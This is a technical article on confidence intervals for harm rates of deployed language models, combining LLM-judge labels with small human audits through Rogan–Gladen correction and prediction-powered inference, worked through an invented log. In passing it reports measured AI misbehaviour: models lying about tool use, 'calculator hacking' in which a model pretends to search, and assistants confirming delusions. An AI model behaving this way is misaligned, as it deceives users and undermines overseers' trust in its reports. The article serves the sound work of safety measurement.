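# Confidence intervals for harm rates in deployed language models, from LLM-judge labels and a small number of human audits

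## What is being estimated, and from what data

The harm rate of a deployed language model is the share of its logged responses that a careful human reviewer would label harmful under a fixed written policy. A company that runs a chat assistant needs this number to decide whether to release a new model and to notice when an old one has got worse. Logs can contain millions of responses, too many for people to read, so companies use another large language model (LLM) as a judge. The LLM judge receives the policy and a response and returns a label or a score. It is cheap enough to run on the whole log, but it makes mistakes. Human reviewers are slower and more expensive, and in practice they review a few thousand responses.

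The task is to estimate the harm rate by combining a very large number of doubtful labels from an LLM judge with a small number of more reliable human labels. The estimate needs a confidence interval, a range that shows how far off it may be. The simplest methods assume that the human-checked responses are a random sample and that responses are independent of one another. Both assumptions fail in real logs, because reviewers look where they expect trouble and a single user may account for forty responses in an afternoon. The central question is whether the interval is still reliable under those conditions.

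### The target and the notation

Let N be the number of responses in the log. For response i, the human label Yᵢ equals 1 if a careful reviewer would call the response harmful under the policy, and 0 otherwise. The harm rate is the average of these labels:

θ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

The policy has to stay fixed, because changing it can change θ even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards because the policies, graders and datasets had all changed.

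θ depends on the log as much as on the policy. Developers often test models on hard prompts, meaning ones that made earlier models fail, and the failure rate on those prompts is a different quantity from θ. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports both rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On the hard prompts, 21% of responses broke the harassment policy, more than 300 times the rate of 63 per 100,000 in ordinary traffic. Both rates are per response, so neither measures the share of users who ever receive a harmful one.

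For every response, the company has recorded features X (language, topic, length, model version, user, time) and the judge label f. A response is "flagged" if f = 1 and "unflagged" if f = 0. Some judges instead return a score between 0 and 1. An audit is a human review of one response. The audit indicator R equals 1 for audited responses and 0 for the rest, and the company knows Y only where R = 1. The data therefore form a table in which the X and f columns are full and the Y column is almost entirely blank.

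A response's selection probability, π(X, f) = P(R = 1 | X, f), is the chance that it gets an audit, given what the log records about it. Much of the literature calls this the propensity score. Sometimes the company sets π and knows it exactly, but often nobody wrote down the rule for choosing which responses to audit.

### An invented log

To see what each method gets right or wrong, suppose the log holds 1,000,000 responses and we know the true harm rate is 0.20%, so 2,000 responses are harmful. The judge flags 80% of the harmful responses (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.5% of the harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). The company can audit 2,000 responses.

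| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 4,990 | 993,010 | 998,000 |
| Total | 6,590 | 993,410 | 1,000,000 |

Even with a specificity of 99.5%, the judge produces more false alarms than correct flags, because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by about 500 to 1. It wrongly flags 0.5% of the 998,000 harmless responses, which is 4,990 false alarms. Only 1,600 of its 6,590 flags are correct, a precision of 24%. The judge flags 0.659% of the log, more than three times the true harm rate. The 400 harmful responses it missed are among 993,410 unflagged ones, so an auditor sampling those at random would have to read about 2,500 on average to find one.

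### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Suppose the company ignores the judge, picks its 2,000 responses by lottery, and the reviewers find 4 harmful ones. The estimate is 4/2,000, or 0.20%, which happens to be exactly right. Another lottery might have turned up two, or seven. The standard error is the typical size of this scatter, formally the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated draws. For a simple random sample of n responses from a much larger log it is

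SE = √( θ(1 − θ) / n )

with the estimate standing in for the unknown θ. Here that comes to about 0.10 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, in this case from just above zero to 0.40%. The formula treats each audit as a separate draw, which is doubtful when ten of the audited responses come from one conversation.

Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but the interval above has about 91%. A random sample of 2,000 responses contains four harmful ones on average, but about 9% of samples contain one or none, and the upper end of the interval then falls below the true rate of 0.20%. Nearly all the misses are in this direction, making the model look safer than it is.

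Coverage can fail much more badly than this without the calculation showing any sign of it. Suppose the company treats the judge's flags as correct and its log as a sample of a million responses from a longer stream of traffic. The estimate is 0.659%, the standard error is 0.008 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.643% to 0.675%. This interval is a twelfth as wide as the one from the lottery, but its coverage is practically zero. A standard error measures how much an estimate varies around its own average, and here that average is 0.659% however long the log is, so more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

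### How a response comes to be audited

In a lottery, every response has the same probability of selection, which is 0.2% in the invented log. In practice, a script typically draws 2,000 random row numbers each month and sends those responses to the reviewers. The audited responses then differ from the rest of the log only by chance.

Few review teams would choose to work this way, since about 1,996 of the 2,000 audits go to harmless responses. The natural alternative is to let the judge's label steer the work. If half the audits go to flagged responses and half to unflagged ones, the reviewers will find about 243 harmful responses instead of four. The raw share of harmful audits is now 12%, sixty times the true rate. That figure is useless as an estimate of θ, but the distortion is repairable, because the rule depended only on something the log records. Statisticians call this situation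 "missing at random", a confusing name for a selection that need not be random at all; "selection on recorded features" is plainer. It requires that audited and unaudited responses with the same record have the same harm rate:

P(Y = 1 | X, f, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X, f, R = 0)

Designs of this kind are common in work on real conversations. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a study of content-moderation labels, sampled 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations for each category of harm, because harmful content is rare in production, and then reweighted the results. Reweighting fails without enough audits of unflagged conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) measures how often users question a chatbot's answers, a milder matter than harm, but its human audit has the same structure, with 600 messages that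 a classifier had put in one of three classes of interest and only 50 that it had left out. It therefore claims precision for each class, but makes no claim about recall (sensitivity) or about accuracy across the whole population. In the invented log, 50 audits of unflagged responses would find 0.02 harmful ones on average.

Selection is hard to correct for when it depends on the harm itself, which is called "missing not at random". Suppose reviewers work through complaints from users. Two responses have the same topic, length and clean label from the judge, but one contains a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the user notices and reports it. That response reaches a reviewer because it is harmful, and nothing in X or f accounts for the difference. Suppose that in the invented log, reviewers audit one in 100 of the unflagged harmful responses and one in 1,000 of the unflagged harmless ones.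 The harm rate among the audited unflagged responses will then be 0.40%, ten times the true rate for all unflagged responses. An analyst who trusts that figure will estimate the harm rate of the whole log at 0.56% instead of 0.20%.

User reactions carry this sort of information. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood deteriorates are roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of its Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. If the log stores a mood score for every conversation and auditors select on that score alone, they are still selecting on a recorded feature, but when users choose what to report, the selection probably depends on something the log doesn't record. Anthropic similarly says that people tend to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its product for conversations that stand out as very good or very bad, so the rated conversations likely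 over-represent both extremes.

An analyst cannot tell which of these situations holds from the table of X, f, R and Y alone. Checking the condition for selection on recorded features requires comparing the harm rates of audited and unaudited responses, and Y is blank for the unaudited ones. The analyst has to argue for the condition from knowledge of how responses came to be audited, or collect new audits.

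### Rates that developers already publish

OpenAI has already made estimates of this kind with a method called Deployment Simulation, which it described in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations with an existing model, deletes the last response, and has the model it plans to release write a new one. A judge built on GPT-5 Thinking grades the new responses, and the share with a given fault is the forecast of that fault's rate after release. After release, the same judge grades real traffic, and the company compares the two rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hate speech and lying about the use of tools.

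The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much worse. Williams and colleagues report that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The rate in production was 35.2 per 100,000. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure rates below about 1 in 200,000 messages.

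The log behind these figures covers only part of ChatGPT traffic. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues describe their rates as most representative of this filtered traffic.

Such forecasts now appear in release documents. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The four decimal places could lead readers to think the measurement is very precise. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI again estimated rates on production-like traffic. That card also gives some reason for caution about the graders. Staff traced a poor hate speech score on a separate set of difficult prompts to requests for translations of offensive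 text, which the policy allows.

Outsiders have no access to production logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They used 19 categories and the same kind of judge. On average, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the production rates, which is surprisingly accurate for prompts two or three years old. They were far less accurate for categories tied to agentic work, where the model carries out long tasks with tools.

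### What the comparison with production can test

Sheahan and Carroll call the production rates "ground truth". The term is fair for their question, whether old public prompts can stand in for fresh private ones, but not for the harm rate. The same judge produced both the forecast and the production rate it is compared with, so any consistent error by the judge appears in both and cancels. In the invented log, a perfect simulation would forecast a flag rate of 0.659% and the production flag rate would match it, but both would be more than three times the true harm rate. The judge's errors also distort changes in the rate. If the number of harmful responses doubled to 4,000, the number of flags would rise by only 24%, from 6,590 to 8,180.

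The published error bars do not account for the judge's errors. Williams and colleagues show one standard error, assuming that every response is an independent draw. With some 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, that is about 3 per 100,000 for harassment, on a rate of 63 per 100,000. A judge that wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 harmless responses would add about 50 per 100,000 to the measured rate. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's judge is that inaccurate, but the error bar would be the same size if it were.

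Only human labels can settle the matter, and few have been published. Williams and colleagues write that their graders had been validated for earlier system cards, but they give no figures for agreement with people. They cite OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which gives two such figures. A monitor that checks the model's reasoning for signs of deception had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% on an internal set of examples. A grader of factual accuracy agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. When staff looked into the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to be better than the humans at spotting errors, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use human labels as the standard. The card's section on disallowed content gives no figure for human agreement with the graders used there, which are the ones behind the harassment rate.

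Sheahan and Carroll tried a different judge in a side experiment that ranked 15 models from four companies, and the ranking hardly changed. But both judges were OpenAI models, so they may well make the same mistakes.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own traffic, has a more explicit human check. It analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 on scales from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for reality distortion, where the assistant confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. That is about 1 in 1,300, according to Anthropic's summary, which also gives rates of 1 in 2,100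 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

The intervals around these rates are narrow. Sharma and colleagues give a rate of 0.048% for users who seemed to have actually taken on a distorted belief, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. Like OpenAI's error bars, these intervals account for sampling error but not for errors by the judge.

For the human check, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales each. The conversations were drawn from those with user feedback and weighted towards the severe end. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%. "Moderate" and "severe" are one level apart, so a judge that often confused them could score well on the within-one-level measure and still be far off on the severe rate. The screening model also dropped about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers would have rated moderate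 or severe on some scale, a comparison that involved no human ratings.

Even a good figure from a test set may not describe the judge's performance on the log. Precision in particular depends on how common harm is in the data. The judge from the invented log has a precision of 24% on that log, but with the same sensitivity and specificity it would have a precision of 99.4% on a test set that is half harmful.

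## Correcting the judge by its measured error rates

If the company knows how often the judge errs in each direction, it can calculate the true harm rate from the flag rate. In the invented log, the flag rate is 0.659% and the true harm rate is 0.20%.

In symbols, the judge's sensitivity is s = P(f = 1 | Y = 1), its specificity is c = P(f = 0 | Y = 0) and its precision is P(Y = 1 | f = 1). The correction uses sensitivity and specificity. A flagged response is either one of the harmful responses, of which the judge catches a share s, or one of the harmless ones, of which it wrongly flags a share 1 − c. The flag rate p is therefore

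p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and it is now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The numerator is the flag rate minus the false alarm rate. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm. In the invented log, the numerator is 0.00659 − 0.005 = 0.00159 and J is 0.795, so the estimate is 0.20%, which matches the true harm rate.

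### How well the specificity must be known

That answer relied on knowing the specificity exactly. With the sensitivity held at 80%, small errors in the specificity have large effects:

| Specificity used | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|
| 99.3% | −0.05% |
| 99.4% | 0.07% |
| 99.5% (correct) | 0.20% |
| 99.6% | 0.33% |

Sensitivity matters far less. Using 70% or 90% instead of 80% gives an estimate of 0.23% or 0.18%.

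Few companies audit enough responses to measure the specificity this precisely. A random sample of 2,000 audited responses contains about 1,996 harmless ones, of which the judge will have wrongly flagged about ten. If it happens to flag twelve, the measured specificity is 99.4% and the estimated harm rate drops to 0.07%. If it flags eight, the estimate is 0.33%. In about 13% of such samples, the judge wrongly flags 14 or more, and the estimate is negative. Measuring the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require auditing about 19,000 harmless responses.

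Published studies have had the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether AI recommenders suggest items that exist in a catalogue. For one dataset, it estimated specificity from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge that was right on 91 of 94 negative examples, a specificity of 96.8%. When the judge's positive rate is below its false positive rate of 3.2%, the paper sets the corrected rate to zero. Such a zero means only that false positives could account for all the judge's positives.

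Low sensitivity can also leave the true rate uncertain after correction. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which monitored AI agents handling transactions, caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge flags one turn in ten, the correction puts the true defect rate between 29% and 56%. The paper gives this range only as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity per kind of defect, not per turn. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true rate from that result.

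### The interval and the choice of audits

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. They start from how much the estimate moves when each input changes slightly: by 1/J for each unit of the flag rate, (1 − θ)/J for each unit of specificity and −θ/J for each unit of sensitivity. Squaring these and multiplying by the variance of each input gives

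Var(θ̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / J²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful audits. With 1,996 harmless and 4 harmful audits, the standard error comes to 0.20 percentage points. The specificity accounts for 94% of the variance. The same 2,000 audits without any judge gave a standard error of 0.10 points, so the correction has doubled it.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, adjust the centre of the interval slightly and cut it off at 0 and 1. Suppose the judge flagged three of the four audited items that were harmful and ten of the 1,996 that were harmless. The 95% interval then runs from zero to 0.71%, while the interval from the audits alone has an upper end of 0.40%.

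In the paper's simulations, the judge had error rates of 10% and 30%, the true rate took 21 values between 0 and 1, and 200 human labels were split evenly between the two classes. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected interval's coverage stayed close to 95% at every true rate, while the interval from the raw judge labels had coverage near zero at most of them. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, the corrected interval's coverage was between 95% and 99% for six models. Neither test included a harm rate of 0.2%, at which a random sample of 200 responses would usually contain no harmful ones.

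If examples in the log are correlated within groups, the interval can instead be computed by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples its 82 scientific papers 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and takes the middle 95% of the corrected rates. This accounts for correlation within a paper but still treats the human-checked examples as independent.

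Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of audits between the two classes. For a judge with few errors, the interval is shortest when

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − c)/(1 − s)) × m₁

In the invented log, this means auditing about 24 harmless responses for every harmful one, or roughly 1,920 and 80. The rule lowers the standard error only from 0.204 to 0.202 points, because most of the error still comes from estimating the specificity. It is also hard to apply, because no one knows which responses are harmful before reviewing them, and finding 80 by random sampling would take about 40,000 audits.

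The judge is worth using only if the corrected estimate has a smaller variance than a plain average of the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues derive the condition for this. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, and 85% is enough only when the true rate is 50%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. The judge in the invented log would need a specificity of about 99.9% to meet it.

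### Comparison with prediction-powered correction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need separate error rates. It takes the flag rate in the log and corrects it by the judge's average error in the audits. When the audits are a lottery, it and the Rogan–Gladen estimator turn out to be versions of one formula:

estimate = harm rate in the audits + w × (flag rate in the log − flag rate in the audits)

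The bracket makes up for a lottery that happened to draw too many or too few flagged responses. PPI sets w to 1. The Rogan–Gladen estimator sets it to 1/J, as an identity in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows. A refinement called PPI++ picks the w that gives the smallest variance. For 2,000 random audits of the invented log, the results are:

| Method | w | Standard error (percentage points) |
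|---|---|---|
| Audits only | 0 | 0.10 |
| PPI++ | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.16 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.26 | 0.20 |

The best weight for a flag is the harm rate among flagged responses (the precision, 24%) minus the almost-zero rate among unflagged ones. An extra flag should therefore add about a quarter of a harmful response to the estimated count, but the Rogan–Gladen estimator adds one and a quarter.

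Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this ordering is general. In large samples with randomly chosen audits, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ has the lowest possible variance in this setting, as do maximum likelihood and an estimator that replaces each judge label with the harm rate among audits with that label.

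Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 responses, with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them. When the judge was right 60% of the time in both classes, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They then built 90% intervals for the win rate in three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 41 to 49 human labels for each pair. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true value, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. PPI intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide. Intervals from PPI++ and the two equivalent methods were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true value close to 90% of the time.

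With random audits there is little reason to choose the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The case for it rests on audits that are not random.

### Constraining the error rates

Another approach keeps the error rates in the model but limits the values they can take. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, call it constrained maximum likelihood. It looks for the values of θ, s and c that make all the observed counts most probable, which means maximising

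n₁₁ log[θs] + n₁₀ log[θ(1 − s)] + n₀₁ log[(1 − θ)(1 − c)] + n₀₀ log[(1 − θ)c] + F log p + U log(1 − p)

Each n counts audited responses, with the human label as the first subscript and the judge label as the second, so n₁₀ is the number of harmful responses the judge missed. F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses without an audit. Without constraints, this is the maximum likelihood method that Chen and colleagues tested. Shen and colleagues also require the sensitivity and the false alarm rate to each lie within a 75% credible interval calculated from the audits. This adds a little bias but reduces the variance.

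On toxic comments and on model responses labelled for safety, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The reductions were largest with the fewest human labels.

The corrected estimate can be very inaccurate when harms are rare. Shen and colleagues simulated a true rate of 1%, with 100 audits, 10,000 further judge labels and a judge that was 99% accurate in both classes. The average estimate was 1.84%, and the root mean squared error was 7.7 percentage points. The share of harmful responses among the 100 audits would have had a root mean squared error of 1 point. Shen and colleagues warn that the judge's error rates are hard to estimate when the audits contain few examples of one class. At a true rate of 1%,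 more than a third of samples of 100 audits contain no harmful response. They also evaluate the method by its squared error, not by the coverage of an interval.

The constraint would be too loose to help much in the invented log. Ten false alarms in 1,996 harmless audits give a 75% interval of roughly 0.37% to 0.74% for the false alarm rate, and that interval is compatible with any harm rate from zero to 0.37%. An earlier version of the work, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, took its limits from known bounds on the judge's performance. Such outside knowledge could help, but only if it were very accurate. Shen and colleagues show that fixing an error rate at a wrong value leaves a bias that more data does not remove, and that for rare failures nearly all of that bias comes from the false alarm rate.

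### When the audits' error rates do not hold in the log

The correction applies a sensitivity and specificity measured in the audits to the whole log. It is valid only if the judge treats audited and unaudited responses with the same human label alike:

P(f = 1 | Y, R = 1) = P(f = 1 | Y, R = 0)

This condition allows some kinds of selection that would badly bias other methods. Suppose user complaints trigger audits of one in 10 harmful responses and one in 1,000 harmless ones, regardless of the judge's label. About 17% of the audited responses are then harmful. But the judge has flagged 160 of the 200 harmful ones and 5 of the 998 harmless ones, so both measured error rates are right and the correction returns the true rate, 0.20%. PPI would give 3.6%, because misses are far more common in these audits than in the log. Lee and colleagues simulated test data with a true rate of 50% and human-labelled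 data with rates from 25% to 75%, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased.

The condition fails when analysts use the judge's label to choose which responses people audit. If half of 2,000 audits go to flagged responses, the judge's sensitivity in the audited sample is 99.8% and its specificity is 57%. The formula then gives a harm rate of −75%. An analyst would notice this impossible rate and could correct the estimate by weighting each audit by the inverse of its selection probability.

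An excess of hard cases in the audit makes the model look safer than it is. This error is more dangerous because the result can look plausible. Suppose a tenth of the harmless responses are hard to judge, such as crime fiction or quoted slurs. The judge wrongly flags 3.2% of these and 0.2% of the rest, so its overall false alarm rate is 0.5%. Reviewers tend to look for difficult material, so hard cases might make up 15% of the harmless audits instead of 10%. The measured false alarm rate is then 0.65%, and the estimated harm rate falls from 0.20% to 0.01%. If hard cases make up 20%, the estimate is negative.

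Error rates can also change from one model to the next. A company might measure the judge on an old model's responses and reuse the figures for a new one, which saves a round of human review. If Δs and Δc are the amounts by which the true sensitivity and specificity on the new model exceed the borrowed ones, Fiedler's formula for the resulting bias is

bias = [ θΔs − (1 − θ)Δc ] / J

where J comes from the borrowed rates. Suppose the new model is exactly as harmful as the old one, but its style lowers the judge's specificity from 99.5% to 99.4%. The company would report that the harm rate had risen from 0.20% to 0.33%.

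Fiedler found an extreme case of this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. When the judge has the same error rates on both models, the specificity cancels out of the comparison and the correction divides the raw difference by J. Here J was 0.38, measured on Qwen's answers, so the correction moved the estimate further from the truth, to −33.0 points. The 95% interval, from −49.3 to −19.4, excluded zero. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model got the direction right, but its estimate of +14.9 points was too high and its interval also missed the true value.

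Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference in J. This check would have clearly revealed the problem in the biology comparison, where J was only 0.09 for Gemma. It did not reveal the problem for mathematics questions, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. The corrected difference in that comparison was −8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, but the true difference was +0.3. The check is even weaker for rare harms, because the drop in specificity that moved the harm rate from 0.20% to 0.33% changes J by only 0.001, far too little for a few thousand audits to detect.

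A larger audit does not establish that the judge's error rates on the audited rows also apply to the target items. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about a difference between two experimental conditions, corrected with error rates from 288 audited rows. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197. More labels would have narrowed it, but the result would still have depended on the audited rows being similar to the 300 target items.

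If the log records what makes a response hard to judge, the company can group responses by that feature, measure the judge's error rates in each group, correct each group's flag rate, and average the results weighted by each group's share of the log. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for short and long responses. This removes the bias in the example with hard cases. But the company must then estimate a separate specificity for each group, and it already had too few audits to estimate a single one well.

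## The prediction-powered estimate when audits are a random sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPI for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine-learning predictions. The method assumes nothing about how good the predictions are, but it requires the careful measurements to come from a random sample, so suppose that the company chooses its audits at random.

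### From the flag rate to the estimate

Let F be the average judge label over the whole log, and let Ȳ and f̄ be the average human and judge labels over the n audits. The estimate is

θ̂ = F + (Ȳ − f̄)

The bracket is the average of Y − f. This difference is −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a harmful response that the judge missed, and 0 when judge and reviewer agree. In the invented log, F is 0.659%. In the earlier audit of 2,000 responses, the judge flagged three of the four harmful responses and ten harmless ones. The correction is (4 − 13)/2,000, or −0.45%, so the estimate is 0.659% − 0.45% = 0.209%.

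This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over all the samples the lottery could have drawn. Over those samples, Ȳ averages to θ and f̄ averages to F, so the estimate averages to θ + F − F = θ. This holds for any judge, however bad. If a judge flagged every response, F and f̄ would both be 1, and the estimate would be the harm rate in the audits. If a judge flagged responses by tossing a coin, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 1.1 percentage points, eleven times that of the audits alone.

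The audits must not have been used to develop the judge. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn against "double-dipping", or using the same labels both to train a model and to correct it. If a company rewrites the judge's prompt until its labels match these 2,000 audits, the judge will probably make fewer errors on them than on the rest of the log, and the correction will be too small.

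Because F is a known number, all the variance comes from the audits:

Var(θ̂) = Var(Y − f) / n

The 95% interval follows from this in the usual way. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues add Var(f)/N to the variance because they treat the log as a sample from a longer stream. With a million responses in the log, this term raises the variance by only 0.2%.

When harm is rare, Var(Y − f) is roughly the share of responses that the judge gets wrong, and Var(Y) is roughly the harm rate. The correction therefore gives a smaller standard error than the audits alone only if the judge makes fewer errors than there are harmful responses. In the invented log, the judge makes 5,390 errors and only 2,000 responses are harmful, so PPI had the larger standard error in the earlier table, 0.164 percentage points against 0.100 for the audits alone. If the audit sample contains 14 false alarms instead of ten,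 the PPI estimate falls from 0.209% to 0.009%, and with six it rises to 0.409%. The audits alone would give 0.20% in all three cases.

Song and colleagues show that when the log is much larger than the audit, the prediction-powered estimate improves on the audit-only estimate if Var(f) < 2 Cov(Y, f). For rare harms, this means that more than half of the judge's flags must be correct, but only 24% are in the invented log.

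### Tuning the weight on the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) dealt with this weakness in *PPI++*. They multiply the judge's contribution by a weight, λ, which is the w in the earlier comparison with the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(F − f̄)

Any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the bracket averages to zero. The variance is

Var(θ̂) = [ Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f) ] / n

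As a function of λ this is a parabola. Its derivative is zero, and the variance smallest, at

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f)

which is the slope of a regression of the human labels on the judge labels. Putting λ* back into the variance gives

Var(θ̂) = (1 − ρ²) Var(Y) / n

where ρ is the correlation between judge and human labels. Var(Y)/n is the variance of the audits alone, so the judge removes a share ρ² of it.

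In the invented log, Cov(Y, f) is 0.00159 and Var(f) is 0.00655, which gives the weight of 0.24 in the earlier table. The correlation between Y and f is 0.44, so the variance is 81% of what it would be without the judge, and the standard error is 0.090 percentage points. Without the judge's million labels, the company would need about 2,480 audits to get the same standard error, 480 more than it needs with them.

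That is a small return, and the reason lies in the false alarms. When harmful and flagged responses are both rare, ρ² is close to the judge's sensitivity times its precision, here 0.80 × 0.24 = 0.19. Two hypothetical improvements to the judge show which of its errors matter more:

| Judge | Precision | ρ² | Standard error (percentage points) | Audits needed without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
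| As in the invented log | 24% | 0.19 | 0.090 | 2,480 |
| Catches every harmful response | 29% | 0.28 | 0.084 | 2,800 |
| Raises a tenth as many false alarms | 76% | 0.61 | 0.062 | 5,120 |

A company that wants a better estimate of a rare harm should therefore reduce the judge's false alarms first, even though misses matter more if the same judge also blocks harmful responses.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates cannot cut the number of labels needed by more than half, as Lyu and Thompson (2026) note in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*. When harms are rare, this limit holds because such a judge makes at least as many errors as there are harmful responses. At most half of its flags are therefore correct, so sensitivity times precision cannot exceed one half. As models get safer, a judge has to become more accurate to save the same share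 of labels.

### The price of estimating λ

The standard error of 0.090 assumes that the company knows λ*, but in practice it has to estimate λ*, usually from the same audits. The *PPI++* paper describes intervals that "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this is true only as the number of labels approaches infinity. With fewer labels, errors in λ add variance, and a judge whose labels correlate weakly with the human labels can make the estimate worse. For normally distributed data and a very large log, PPI++ helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.10 for 100 labels and 0.02 for 2,000.

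Using the same audits to estimate both λ and the harm rate can also bias the harm rate estimate slightly, and it tends to make the calculated standard error too small. Mani and colleagues found intervals that were too narrow for this reason on real data. Their remedy is cross-fitting, in which the analyst splits the audits in two, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results.

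A correlation of 0.44 is far above the threshold for 2,000 labels, but harm labels are far from normally distributed. On average, an audit sample from the invented log contains about 13 flagged responses, of which about three are harmful. λ depends almost entirely on that fraction and could easily be 0.12 or 0.36. With cross-fitting on two halves, the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.098 percentage points, so most of the gain over using the audits alone is lost.

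A company that audits every month can avoid much of this problem by taking λ from earlier months. The exact value matters little. In the invented log, any fixed λ between 0.15 and 0.33 gives a standard error of about 0.091 or less, and any value between 0 and 0.48 gives a smaller standard error than the audits alone. If the judge or the traffic has changed since those earlier months, the old λ may no longer be the best, but the estimate stays unbiased.

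### The same estimators in survey sampling

Survey statisticians developed both estimators decades earlier, for settings where they might know some facts about every member of a population from a census but measure the outcome for only a sample. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) shows that PPI for an average is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and that PPI++ is the generalized regression estimator (GREG), with λ as the regression coefficient. The original PPI paper mentions the difference estimator, but Mozer argues that the literature since then has not fully acknowledged this earlier work.

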